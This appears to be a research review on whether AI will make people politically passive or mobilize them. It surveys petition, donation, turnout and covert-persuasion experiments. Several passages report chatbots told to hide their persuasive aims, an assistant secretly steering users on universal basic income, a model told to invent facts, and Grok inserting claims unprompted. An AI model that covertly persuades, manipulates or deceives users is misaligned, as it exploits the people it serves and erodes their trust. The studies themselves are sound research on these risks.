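# Will AI make people passive or mobilize them? Whether two claims about epistemic harm conflict

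## The two claims and when they would conflict

Epistemic harm is damage to people's ability to form true beliefs, know whom to trust, or reason together. Writers on artificial intelligence (AI) have predicted such harm since at least 2018, largely because software can now produce convincing text, voices and video at almost no cost. They appear to disagree about what people harmed in this way will do. The withdrawal claim is that people will become passive, doubting everything, depending on machines for answers, and dropping out of news and politics. The mobilization claim is that people will become active on someone else's behalf, giving whoever manipulates them their votes or money and, in the worst versions, their willingness to fight.

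Read quickly, these look like opposite forecasts. Whether they really are depends on details that the original texts often leave out.

### The withdrawal claim

*What's Worse Than Fake News?* (Ovadya, 2018) opens with the question "Which hurts civilization more: no one believing anything, or everyone believing lies?" Aviv Ovadya, then chief technologist at the University of Michigan's Center for Social Media Responsibility, feared an "infopocalypse", a breakdown of the public exchange of ideas once anyone could fake a recording of a world leader ordering a nuclear strike. He left the question open. Both possibilities concern what people believe, which doesn't settle what they would do. Someone who believes nothing may still vote out of loyalty, and people may believe a lie without acting on it.

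His account of behavior comes from an interview the same year, *He Predicted the 2016 Fake News Crisis* (Warzel, 2018), in which he explained "reality apathy" using the example of an inbox. If software can write every spam message in the voice of a friend, the reader cannot tell real messages from fake ones and ends up ignoring them all. He expected people to start treating news the same way, leaving democracy without the informed public it needs. He added that such apathy was already common in places where information is poor and people assume it is wrong, but he worried that it would reach developed societies.

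Two years later, Wehsener, an analyst at the research group Technology for Global Security, developed the phrase into a fuller forecast in *Digital Threats to Democracy*. Wehsener described reality apathy as the sense that improving anything in the world is too hard, and identified two causes. The first is a flood of slanted and fabricated material. People who meet it cannot pick out the facts that matter, so they go numb and come to mistrust the media, public institutions and elections. The second is constant news of disasters that viewers can do nothing about, which produces learned helplessness, the habit of giving up after repeated failure to change anything. Because this news can be true, even a perfect detector of fakes would address only the first cause.

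The experts Wehsener interviewed thought that political mobilization, voter turnout and genuine public debate could all decline within about ten years. She gave no figures for these possibilities.

### The mobilization claim

The Center on Long-Term Risk's 2020 essay *Persuasion Tools*, by Daniel Kokotajlo, starts from the different worry that people would become too easy to recruit. It lists six kinds of tool. Analyzers use data to shape propaganda, feeders choose what each person sees, chatbots talk to the target directly, and coaches advise a human who does the talking. The two more exotic kinds are drugs that make people suggestible and inputs crafted to make an AI system switch sides.

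Kokotajlo's main argument is that better versions of these tools would make ideologies harder to leave and faster to spread, because a movement can use them both to make its members more resistant to rivals and to win new members. Large movements would have better tools than small ones, because they have more money and data to build them and the tools improve with use. He expected the result to be fewer, stronger and more internally uniform ideologies, and a higher risk of revolution, sectarian conflict and even a third world war.

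He labeled all this speculation. He thought progress would probably be gradual and that defenses would improve too, so collective reasoning would get worse but not collapse. He gave a 5% chance that the problem would prove more important than AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems do what people intend. He wrote this before good chatbots existed.

Ovadya had similar fears. In the interview with Warzel, he described "human puppets", a future cross-border market in people whom a buyer can manipulate. He called such long-range scenarios far-fetched but would not rule them out. He also described "polity simulation", in which bots flood legislators with pleas from constituents who do not exist. This only imitates mobilization, since no citizen has to do anything.

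In *Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms*, Schroeder, Lutscher and colleagues (2026) make both forecasts about African states in conflict or under partly authoritarian rule, using Mali and Ethiopia as cases. They define a malicious swarm as a group of AI agents that keep lasting identities or roles, adapt to how people respond, and pursue a shared goal of influence with some independence from human operators. They write that swarms could flood the channels of public discussion until people withdraw from it through "uncertainty and fatigue", and that around elections the same systems "could mobilize some groups while discouraging others". The two predictions appear in consecutive paragraphs, and the researchers see no tension between them. They also report that there is no clear evidence so far that fully autonomous swarms are running influence campaigns at scale.

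### From exposure to action

Each claim depends on three steps: people encounter some content or persuader, their beliefs or trust change, and they then act or stop acting. If any step fails, so does the prediction.

The exposure that the withdrawal claim depends on is easier to achieve, because a flood of fakes reaches people who never asked for it, whereas a persuader has to get people to stay and listen. Experiments can avoid that difficulty. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) paid people to talk with chatbots, and they warn that payment secured a degree of captive attention, which a persuader outside a study would have to win. A companion app that someone opens every evening may come closer to having captive attention than an advertisement does.

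At the second link, the withdrawal claim depends on general skepticism, the change Ovadya and Wehsener feared, in which a person believes less of everything, true or false. Suppose a person believes 80% of the true news items they see and 40% of the false ones. Their discernment is the gap of 40 points. If a warning about fakes changes the figures to 80% and 20%, discernment rises to 60 points and the person is better off. If it changes them to 60% and 20%, discernment stays at 40 points and the person has only become more skeptical. A survey that covers only false items would record the same improvement in both cases.

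For the mobilization claim, the second link is usually persuasion, which means changing what someone believes or favors. It may instead be affective polarization, a growing dislike of the other political side that can leave policy views unchanged. Neither amounts to manipulation, which is influence that bypasses or deceives a person's judgment. A chatbot persuades a user to sign a petition if it gives true reasons the user can inspect, but it manipulates the user if it invents a deadline or poses as a neighbor. The mobilization claim is about people who act for someone else's ends, so a rise in petition signing or turnout does not establish that harm without evidence of how the persuader brought it about.

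Mobilization in the strict sense belongs to the last link. It means getting people to act on a cause, whether or not their opinion of it changed. Hackenburg and colleagues distinguish persuading people who are unconvinced from mobilizing people who already sympathize. Sympathizers can therefore be mobilized without the middle link. Demobilization means getting people not to act when they otherwise would have. *AI Poses Risks to Democratic and Social Systems* (Guzman Piedrahita, Banerjee and colleagues) gives the example of robocalls in January 2024 that imitated Joe Biden's voice. The calls reached an estimated 25,000 New Hampshire voters days before the presidential primary and urged them to "save their vote" for November. A listener who obeyed would have stayed home without losing interest in politics, and perhaps because they cared about it strongly.

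Researchers usually measure any of these changes as an average effect, which is the difference in mean outcome between people assigned to a treatment, such as a persuasive chatbot, and people assigned to a comparison group. They tend to report effects on actions in percentage points. For opinions, they often use standard deviations because scales vary between studies. A standard deviation is the typical spread of answers in the sample. If it is 1.5 points on a seven-point scale, an effect of 0.2 standard deviations is a shift of 0.3 points.

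### The test for a contradiction

The two claims contradict each other only if they concern the same people, period and act. For example, AI cannot both raise and lower turnout among voters under 30 in a single election, but both claims may be true of different voters, elections or acts. AI might also leave turnout unchanged, which would make both claims false, so evidence against one is not evidence for the other.

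Both claims can most easily hold if different people respond differently. In their paper on Africa, Schroeder and colleagues cite an estimate that 36% of people in the region used the internet in 2025, compared with 74% worldwide. Swarms would at first reach mostly this connected minority. Where internet access differs by region, ethnicity or party, a campaign could mobilize one constituency or make another passive without the rest of the country seeing it.

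One harm may also lead to the other. An older theory holds that isolated people are the easiest to mobilize, in which case withdrawal would make people easier to manipulate. Withdrawal can also follow activism. Some of the experts Wehsener interviewed imagined citizens who accept that their activism will change nothing and then stop.

The same person may also give up one activity and take up another. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2025), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, expect distrust to push some users out of public platforms and into private groups. That would look like withdrawal in a platform's data, though these users may be arguing about politics as much as ever. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay quotes an online commenter who raises a more troubling possibility, that people who have learned that arguments are traps may stop weighing them and judge speakers by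 signs of group membership that are hard to fake. Such a person would look deeply skeptical on a survey but might still turn out whenever their group asked them to.

Finally, a manipulator may want both outcomes at once. In the Ethiopian case, Schroeder and colleagues draw on earlier research into a government-organized "media army" that uses paid activists and influencers, coordinates messaging and tries to mobilize Ethiopians abroad. It aims both to activate supporters and to drown out competing accounts of events. People do most of this work, though AI-generated images, video and music have begun to circulate in the country's campaign for access to the Red Sea. Platform owners have different interests because their revenue depends on engagement. Schroeder and colleagues point out in the earlier paper that a mass departure of users would hurt these owners and give them reason to step in.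 The researchers doubt that platforms would remove the manipulation entirely, and expect them to adjust it to a level that keeps users both active and reasonably settled.

### A worked example

Suppose there are 1,000 voters, 500 on each side, and 60% of each side would vote. The result is a tie at 300 votes each. Then a campaign raises turnout among its supporters to 64% and lowers it among its opponents to 56%.

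| Scenario | Side A | Side B | Votes cast | Margin for A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No campaign (60% and 60%) | 300 | 300 | 600 | 0 |
| A mobilized, B demobilized (64% and 56%) | 320 | 280 | 600 | 40 |
| Same, with heavier demobilization (64% and 50%) | 320 | 250 | 570 | 70 |
| Persuasion only: 20 of B's voters switch to A | 320 | 280 | 600 | 40 |

In the second row, turnout stays at 600 and nobody has changed their mind, but the tie has become a 40-vote margin. The average effect on turnout is zero because turnout rises by 4 points in one half of the electorate and falls by 4 points in the other. A researcher who compared only the overall turnout of contacted and uncontacted voters would conclude that the campaign did nothing, but would find both effects by splitting the sample by side.

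In the third row, both claims hold in a single election. Turnout across the electorate falls by 30 votes, as the withdrawal claim predicts, while one side votes at a higher rate than it otherwise would have. The last row has the same vote totals as the second but a different cause, so election returns alone cannot show whether a campaign changed 20 minds or none. Telling these cases apart requires a record of who voted and what those people believed before and after the campaign. The four-point shifts were chosen to keep the arithmetic easy and are not estimates of what real campaigns achieve.

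### What the reconciliation costs

There are many ways to make both claims true, but if more activity and less activity both count as proof of harm, no evidence can count against it. The literature sometimes comes close to this. Schroeder and colleagues note that the Russian Internet Research Agency's 2016 Twitter campaign had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They add that the agency also meant to spread uncertainty and distrust. That is a fair point about its aims, but unless researchers measure distrust among users who saw the posts and compare it with distrust among similar users who did not, the same argument could be used to deny that any campaign had failed.

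Opposite outcomes can both be harmful, just as blood pressure can be too high or too low. In *The Generative AI Paradox*, Ferrara (2026) gives a current version of Ovadya's question, in which societies drift toward credulity (believing convincing fabrications) or cynicism (believing nothing, including true evidence). He argues that both undermine accountability. This pair is testable because a healthy state lies between the two and a survey can detect it. If people still believe true items and reject false ones, neither failure has happened. Activity and passivity have no agreed midpoint, such as a share of citizens who should be signing petitions.

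So each claim has to specify who is affected, what act changes, when, and compared with what. Wehsener specifies citizens of democracies, turnout and debate, and a ten-year horizon, but not whether turnout would fall below its present level or below what it would have been without the flood. The Center on Long-Term Risk essay gives a comparison, between tools and the slower-improving defenses against them, but is vague about which people would do what. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues handle a similar pair of predictions more carefully. They expect reliance on similar AI models to narrow the range of arguments heard in public, while personalized assistants entrench each user's private beliefs. They call these dynamics "compatible but distinct", and the first can be measured by the variety of public arguments, the second by a person's readiness to revise a belief.

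By this standard the founding texts hardly conflict over action, since nobody on the mobilization side predicts that everyone will march. They do conflict over an earlier step, whether targeted messaging will persuade people. Wehsener thought that overloaded consumers could grow apathetic to it, while the Center on Long-Term Risk essay predicts that it will get better at winning recruits. Both cannot be true of the same audience in the same years. An experiment could test which is right by showing one group fabricated news for a month, leaving a second group alone, and then having the same chatbot try to recruit both. If the first group is harder to recruit, apathy is a partial defense against manipulation, and each harm limits the other. If it is easier to recruit, apathy offers little protection, and the two harms reinforce each other.

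## Experiments in which chatbots got people to sign petitions and give money

Experiments since 2025 so far favor the Center on Long-Term Risk essay over Wehsener on whether targeted messages will persuade people or meet with apathy. In a few minutes, a chatbot can change people's opinions and get them to sign a petition or give money. But the conversations that changed the most minds did not produce the most action, which complicates the mobilization claim.

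### The petition experiment

Hackenburg and colleagues ran their experiment twice, with 8,000 people in September 2025 and 9,950 in March 2026. Some took part both times, so the total was 14,779 UK adults. Each round used eight real petitions from established organizations, including one from the Electoral Reform Society to make seats in parliament match how people vote and one from Compassion in World Farming to end the suffering of mother pigs.

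Participants rated their support for a randomly chosen petition and for the organization behind it. They then chatted with a current AI model, such as GPT-4.1 or Claude Opus 4.6, that had been instructed to get them to sign without revealing this aim. Conversations averaged about five exchanges and seven minutes. Roughly a fifth of participants, the comparison group, instead talked with an AI about an unrelated topic, such as recycling or artificial sweeteners.

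Afterwards everyone rated the petition again and said whether they wanted to sign it. Those who did could open a separate page, enter their first and last names and email address, agree to receive updates from the organization, and press the button. They could stop at any point. The researchers counted only people who completed every step, and the signatures went to the real petition.

The conversations raised the share of people who signed by 12.8 percentage points in September and 19.7 in March. The researchers changed two of the petitions and most of the prompts between rounds, so the increase doesn't show that the models got better at getting people to sign. One prompt used in both rounds told the model to supply facts about the issue, and its effect rose from about 12 points to 16.2.

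The September participants could also help in other ways, but the effects were weaker. People who had talked about the petition gave its sponsor 8p more of their study bonus. They were also 11.3 percentage points more likely to leave money with that sponsor when they could move it to another charity. In the most tedious option, participants could click the screen up to 100 times to earn the organization 3p per click. The persuasive conversation added 2.3 clicks, worth about 7p, but this effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out a petition on child poverty.

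These results sound more impressive than they should because the comparison group had no conversation about its petition. The 19.7 points compare a chatbot campaign with no campaign, so they do not show how much a leaflet or a volunteer making the same request would have achieved. Hackenburg and colleagues reviewed earlier petition experiments and found that the chatbots' effects matched or exceeded many of those from face-to-face canvassing and direct messages, though the earlier studies vary a great deal.

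### Opinions and signatures

Earlier research gave good reason to expect that the most convincing chatbot would also collect the most signatures. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 models argue with 76,977 UK adults about 707 political issues. The average conversation moved opinions by 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. A conversation with one of the stronger models moved them 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message by the same model. In a follow-up to part of the study, 36% to 42% of the effect remained a month later.

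Facts seemed to make the chatbots persuasive. Models told to use facts and evidence moved people's opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people had feared most, added less than half a point. The researchers estimated that a chatbot with every advantage they tested would move opinions by 15.9 points, and by 26.5 among people who began by disagreeing.

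Hause Lin and colleagues found a similar pattern in elections. In their study, summarized in *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025), more than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Support for the candidate it argued for rose by 2 to 3 points out of 100. Vargiu and Nai put the usual effect of political advertising on vote choice at less than one percentage point. A chatbot discussing a Massachusetts ballot measure on psychedelic drugs moved people by more than 10 points. Supplying facts was again one of the best predictors of success, and explicit calls to vote were less persuasive.

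The petition experiment replicated the result about facts for opinions but not for signing. In September, prompting the chatbot to give facts about the issue raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for other prompts. Signing rose by about the same amount with either kind of prompt, 12 points for facts and 13 for the others. Versions of the chatbot that participants said they learned more from also tended to change their opinions more, with correlations of 0.87 in September and 0.85 in March. Those versions did not tend to get more people to sign, with correlations of −0.15 and −0.16.

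The March round then compared eight strategies, all of which raised signing. Giving facts about the issue raised it least, by 16.2 points, even though facts are among the best ways to change opinions. Getting people to plan when, where and how they would act raised it by 21.2 points, and leading them through increasingly strong commitments, from shared values to an explicit pledge, raised it by 20.6. Other prompts appealed to emotion or to the regret people would feel if they did nothing, told participants they were the kind of person who acts on their values, or gave evidence that individual actions make a difference. A combined prompt that let the model choose among these strategies raised signing most, by 23.7 points.

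Still, the eight strategies differed less in their effect on signing than the theories behind them would suggest. The weakest had about four-fifths of the average effect. The strategies' effects on support for the petition varied more, from 0.02 to 0.25 standard deviations. Once someone is in the conversation, how the chatbot argues seems to matter a good deal for changing their mind but much less for getting their signature.

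In September, the correlation between effects on support and effects on signing was 0.05 across the 15 combinations of model and conversation type. In March, it was 0.18 across the eight strategies. Neither differs reliably from zero. But these figures compare versions of the chatbot, so they do not show that a person's opinion of a petition has no bearing on whether that person signs. They are also based on very few points, so they are imprecise. By the standard formula, a correlation of 0.18 across eight strategies is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. The result for the factual prompt is better evidence that effects on opinion and action differ, because the prompt had an advantage on opinions in both rounds but no advantage on signing in either.

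Opinions changed mostly among participants who did not already support the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from those who did. A check found that the pattern was not explained by supporters having no room left to rise on the seven-point scale. The pattern also helps explain a finding by Lin and colleagues that might seem to conflict with it, that chatbots moved opponents of a candidate more than supporters. That study measured preference, which has little room to increase in convinced supporters, but such people may still not have got around to signing a petition.

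This is a narrower kind of mobilization than the one in the Center on Long-Term Risk essay, which was about movements that convert people and then keep them. A charity or party with a list of lukewarm sympathizers could use the petition result right away. But a movement that wants to turn strangers into activists would need the chatbot both to persuade people and to get them to act, and a prompt that suits one job may not suit the other.

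### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested whether chatbots persuade better than capable people do. Across four experiments, 6,923 people held 18,978 text conversations without being told whether their partner was a human or a machine. In the first three experiments, the partner tried to raise their agreement with one of ten UK policy positions.

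The researchers tried to make the human persuaders as strong as possible. They chose one group through a four-round tournament among 1,154 online survey workers. They also let elite debaters choose the issues and paid them for about eight hours of research. The best performers could win £1,000.

| Human persuaders | Effect on agreement (points out of 100) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary survey workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
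| 87 tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters, including 4 world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 43 of the same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters' coaching consisted of two four-hour sessions with the AI that had beaten them. They could read its instructions, see how far each of their own conversations had moved the other person, and check what the AI would have said at any point. Afterwards they wrote longer messages with about 50% more factual claims, but their improvement was too small to distinguish from chance.

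Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies did close the gap. Debaters wrote replies of 54 words on average and took about 95 seconds over each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0, with a margin of error of under two points either way. The number of checkable claims it made per conversation fell from 37 to about 12.

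The researchers conclude that AI is more persuasive because it delivers more information, and the comparison across groups supports them. The number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between kinds of persuader. But participants also rated the slowed AI as less enjoyable and less understanding, so some of the lost advantage may come from making them wait a minute and a half for each short reply. Those ratings fell only about half as much as ratings of how strong the AI's arguments were and how much it had taught them.

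### The donation contest

In their last experiment, the same researchers measured donations instead of opinions. They hired 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised funds for Save the Children from 2016 to 2023, and tested them against Claude Opus 4.6. Participants had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity after the conversation. Compared with people who had chatted about something unrelated, those who talked to a canvasser gave 6.6p more and those who talked to the AI gave 21.3p more.

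The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with the AI than with the canvassers, and the AI's donors gave 12.9p more of their pound. So part of the AI's advantage came from larger gifts by people who might well have given to a canvasser too. Similarly, the chatbot in the petition experiment worked best on people who were already sympathetic.

The donation result need not contradict the finding that facts are a poor way to produce action, even though the researchers told Claude to use facts, because those facts were about what a donation achieves. Someone who already thinks child poverty is wrong may still doubt that a pound will make any difference. The weakest prompt in the petition experiment gave evidence that the cause was important, which a sympathizer already accepts.

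It is also unclear whether facts raised the money at all. Participants rated how their partner had influenced them, and the AI's largest leads over the canvassers were on helping them plan their action and on building up commitment. Its lead on explaining the impact of a donation was smaller, although that was the one thing it was instructed to do. These ratings don't clearly separate the kinds of influence, since the AI scored higher on every item and people may have rated a convincing partner highly on everything. The experiment also didn't include a slowed-down AI or one with different instructions. It does establish that, by text, the AI raised more than three times as much as the canvassers. The idea that the AI persuades through the sheer volume of information it provides fits the opinion experiments well but remains untested for donations.

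In September 2026 the researchers surveyed participants again. Among those who returned, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The donors got another £1 about four and a half months after their conversation and chose again what to give, but neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on what they gave. The fading therefore limits lasting persuasion more than one-off mobilization, because an opinion that fades before election day does little for a campaign, while the campaign keeps any money and signatures it collects on the spot.

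### Turnout

Voting takes more effort than signing a form, and chatbots have had smaller effects on it. *Can Conversing with a Computer Increase Turnout?* (Mann, 2020) studied people who had already chosen to use Resistbot, a political chatbot that predates today's language models and used much simpler technology. Reminding them to vote, and telling them where and when, raised turnout by 1.8 percentage points in a 2019 election. Resistbot's own unpublished experiments in 2018 had found smaller increases.

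Newer chatbots that only inform voters have taught people a good deal but moved few of them to act. In October 2024, Ash, Galletta and Opocher (*BallotBot*) gave about half of 1,463 California voters a chatbot that answered questions using the state's official voter guide, and gave the rest the guide itself. Chatbot users answered detailed questions 18% more accurately. When invited to look into something that mattered to their own vote, they spent 80% longer on it. After the election, the researchers found no clear difference between the two groups in how many people said they had voted.

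Semra Sevi, a political scientist at the University of Toronto, and colleagues tested a similar tool, designed to be neutral, on nearly 2,900 Americans under 35 with no party affiliation. Macdonald (2026) reports for the university that participants' knowledge of the parties' positions on issues they cared about improved by about 13 points, but the tool had little effect on their voting intentions.

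These studies differ too much in their participants and measures for a strict comparison, but they are consistent with the petition experiment. A simple reminder that listed a polling place got some people to vote, while a patient and accurate explanation of the issues apparently did not. If that holds up, the chatbots most likely to mobilize voters are those built to ask people to do something, and making voters better informed is a separate goal.

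### How far this supports the mobilization claim

The experiments establish the last step, from conversation to action, for acts that require little effort or sacrifice. Signing took about a minute, and the donations came out of money the researchers had just given participants. AppcoUK's real campaigns for Save the Children raised £824,297 from 22,583 donors, or about £36 each. The experiments don't show that a chatbot could persuade someone to give £36 of their own money, let alone join a protest or a militia. The effect nearly disappeared in the clicking task, which suggests that it may weaken quickly as the required effort increases.

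One counterargument is that small acts lead to larger ones. Everyone who signed a petition also gave the organization an email address and permission to use it. Campaigners value petitions partly for that reason, and psychologists have long studied how a small favor prepares people for a bigger request. The donation follow-up doesn't support this counterargument, since people who had talked to the AI were no more generous the next time, but the researchers did not have another persuader ask them.

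Whether any of this counts as manipulation is harder to settle. In the Google DeepMind study *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) say that rational persuasion must be open about its goals as well as give sound reasons. The petition chatbots were not open, because they were instructed to hide their goals. By contrast, participants in the election study by Lin and colleagues knew that the AI would try to persuade them, according to Nature Asia (2025), and many still shifted their views.

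The strategies fall at different points between rational persuasion and manipulation. People can look up a claim about how farms keep pigs. Asking for a series of increasingly large pledges is closer to manipulation, because it relies on people's reluctance to contradict what they said a minute ago, but it beat the plain facts by only 4.4 points. A chatbot limited to facts would have kept most of the effect on signing.

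Outright deception has not helped chatbots persuade people much. In the 2025 study of 707 issues, Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make up its information. The model told more falsehoods but was no more persuasive. Akbulut and colleagues tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India, comparing it with one-sided information cards. The model changed beliefs and behavior, but how often it used manipulative techniques did not consistently predict how well it succeeded. A rule against manipulation by chatbots might therefore leave most of their influence in place.

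That is reassuring only if people check the reasons they are given, and there is little sign that they do. For one version of GPT-4o, 78% of claims were accurate under other prompts, but only 62% were when it was told to include many facts. In the contest with human experts, Hackenburg and colleagues found almost no relationship between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and participants' sense that the persuader had lied. A false statistic works about as well as a true one if nobody looks it up. Giving people false statistics is deception by the definition used here, even when the model was only following an instruction to be informative.

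The other large difference between these experiments and politics is attention. Participants in the 2025 study could leave after two exchanges without losing their pay, and they stayed for seven on average, so some evidently found the conversation worth having. But they had come to take part in a paid study. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, argues that persuading someone is easy compared with getting their attention. He cites an estimate by Zhongren Chen and colleagues that AI persuasion costs $48 to $75 per persuaded voter once the price of reaching people is included, against $100 for traditional methods. Covert influence in everyday chatbot use avoids the problem of getting attention, but in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), an open conversation moved opinions ten times as far.

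Tappin (2025), in *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness*, argues that popular content can reach a hundred times as many people as ordinary content, whereas a very persuasive message is rarely a hundred times as persuasive as an average one. If a chatbot raised signing by 20 percentage points but only 1,000 people talked to it, it would gain 200 signatures. A forgettable post that raised signing by one point among 100,000 people would gain 1,000.

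The experiments needed willing participants, which also limits what we can learn from them about withdrawal. Ash and colleagues cite a 2024 Pew survey in which 59% of American adults felt worn out by the amount of election coverage. Someone that tired of politics is unlikely to volunteer for a conversation about it, and may well close a campaign's chatbot when it appears. The experiments show that people who will talk to a chatbot about politics can be moved to act, so they count against Wehsener's forecast for that group. But her forecast was mainly about people who have stopped listening, and hardly any of them would have signed up for the experiments.

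## Covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use and the 2026 US midterms

The petition and donation experiments paid people to have a conversation designed to persuade them. A company that runs a popular chatbot would not need to pay anyone, because its users come back on their own, and it could slip political arguments into answers about other things. Elon Musk's chatbot Grok did this clumsily in May 2025, when it brought up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Subtler persuasion would be harder to detect and could continue for months with each user.

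If covert persuasion in ordinary chatbot use worked well, manipulators would no longer need to win people's attention, and the mobilization claim would be much stronger. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested this kind of persuasion on registered voters in the summer before the 2026 midterms.

### Eight weeks with a biased assistant

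The researchers built their own AI assistant, with web search, voice mode and most other features of commercial chatbots. They emailed 4.97 million voters in California, Florida and South Dakota and offered to pay them for using it. Fewer than one in a thousand enrolled, 4,423 in total. For the first four weeks, participants did small paid tasks, such as planning a trip or checking a political claim, to get them to know and trust the assistant.

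The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups. In the covert group, 1,422 people had an assistant with a hidden instruction to argue against their view of universal basic income (UBI), a regular cash payment to everyone with no conditions. When a conversation touched on jobs, taxes, poverty or automation, the assistant was told to add a sentence or two for or against UBI, at most once per conversation and only if there was a natural opening.

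Another 1,106 people used the assistant without the instruction. The last 632 also used it without the instruction, but in the closing survey they had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view of UBI, while everyone else chatted with it about autumn. People in all three groups earned $4 for each of the eight weeks in which they had at least ten conversations.

The covert assistant barely changed anyone's mind about UBI, even though the topic was a favorable one for persuasion. Few Americans have firm views on UBI, politicians as different as Donald Trump and Bernie Sanders have endorsed similar ideas, and it fits into everyday talk about work and money.

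| Result | Covert, over eight weeks | Overt, one conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in opinion (standard deviations) | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift on a yes-or-no version of one question (percentage points) | 1 | 21 |
| Typical length of the text about UBI in one conversation (words) | 54 | 212 |
| Increase in users' sense that it was trying to persuade them (standard deviations) | 0.13 | 1.55 |
| Increase in users' sense that it was biased (standard deviations) | 0.12 | 1.28 |

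On the five-point answer scale, the covert effect is about 0.05 points and the overt effect is about half a point. The covert effect is barely distinguishable from zero; its margin of error runs from zero to 0.069 standard deviations. The yes-or-no version counts support for a payment of $1,500 a month as a vote in favor and every other answer as a vote against. On that measure, the covert group's difference of one percentage point could easily be due to chance.

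### Why the covert assistant moved people so little

Part of the reason is that most conversations offered no natural chance to bring up UBI. After five weeks, the subject had come up with only a third of the covert group. The researchers responded by adding an economics story to the daily news digest and conversation starters about money to the home page, for all three groups so that the comparison remained fair. Exposure rose to 60% by the end, a level that would have taken another 11 weeks to reach at the earlier pace.

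If the hidden instruction affected only the people who encountered the topic, its effect on them is the average effect divided by their share of the group, or 0.034 / 0.60 = 0.057 standard deviations, about a sixth of the overt effect. This estimate is slightly too low, because some replies mentioned UBI without arguing the side the assistant had been told to take. Velez and colleagues therefore counted only people who received at least one argument for that side. Among those who answered the final survey, the instruction raised the share who did by 51 percentage points, which gives an effect of 0.068 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the overt effect.

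The overt conversation's tenfold advantage is therefore the product of two factors. The first, of about two, arises because roughly half the covert group never received an argument. If that had been the only problem, the covert group would have moved by about 0.18 standard deviations. The second, of about five, applies even to people who did receive an argument.

The length of the arguments probably explains some of that. If AI persuades mainly by supplying a lot of information, as the contests with debaters suggest, a 54-word aside should do less than a conversation with four times as much content. The researchers also predicted from each person's earlier conversations how many openings they would give the assistant. The third of people predicted to give the most had 1.87 persuasive conversations on average, compared with 0.78 for the third predicted to give the fewest, but the effect on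 them was no larger. Still, two remarks in eight weeks is very few, so this comparison is little evidence of what a chatbot that returns to a subject every day would do.

Timing also explains some of the difference between the overt and covert effects. The researchers measured the overt effect minutes after the conversation, while many people in the covert group had heard their last argument days or weeks before. Among people who had given the assistant an opportunity to make an argument within 24 hours of the final survey, the estimated effect of actually receiving one was 0.14 standard deviations, about two-fifths of the overt effect. With a seven-day window, it was 0.087. These groups are not random, because they depend on what people chose to talk about, but the pattern suggests that the effect fades.

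The overt effect presumably fades as well. Velez and colleagues had planned a second survey four weeks later but dropped it when the covert effect turned out to be so small. If the overt effect faded as fast as the opinion shifts in the 2025 study of 707 issues, it would have been 0.13 to 0.15 standard deviations a month later. That is about four times the covert effect in the whole group, but only about twice the effect on the people the covert assistant reached. The tenfold gap measured on the day of the survey therefore probably overstates the lasting difference.

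The experiment also does not show that secrecy makes persuasion fail. In July, before the UBI test, the same researchers secretly told the assistant to praise social media's effects on mental health to some participants and give others a balanced account. They then paid everyone to discuss social media with it. The biased version moved opinions by 0.17 standard deviations, and 0.10 remained three weeks later. By the end of September the effect had faded to 0.03, which could be chance. This test was not preregistered and covered only one topic, but it suggests that a covertly biased chatbot can influence people when they raise the subject themselves.

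How far the assistant moved people also depended on which side it argued. Arguments for UBI fitted more easily into ordinary conversation than arguments against it, which tended to begin by conceding the policy's benefits. The covert assistant moved opponents of UBI by 0.057 standard deviations and supporters by 0.022, whereas the overt chatbot moved supporters more. It may therefore be easier to use a chatbot to promote a new benefit than to stop one, whatever the merits of the case.

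### Detection, and what a bolder company might do

Velez and colleagues argue that if a company gave its chatbot a blunter instruction to get a larger effect, users would notice and leave. Even the restrained version made people rate the assistant as slightly more biased and left them 0.11 standard deviations less willing to keep using or recommend it. The researchers also argue that outside auditors could catch such a scheme by regularly sending a chatbot the same questions and watching for a political shift in its answers.

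The evidence that users would leave is weaker. People in the covert group sent about as many messages as everyone else and trusted the assistant just as much. But they were all paid to use it, so we can't infer from their behavior what unpaid users would do. Unpaid users might switch to a competitor at once, or complain but stay because the chatbot is adapted to their preferences and helps them with their work.

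The result could be too high because opinions on abortion or a presidential candidate should be harder to change than opinions on UBI, and because the payments led people to have more conversations than they otherwise would have. It could also be too low, since participants knew that they were in a study and might see persuasive material, and the researchers relied on an instruction alone, whereas a developer could train a model to be persuasive.

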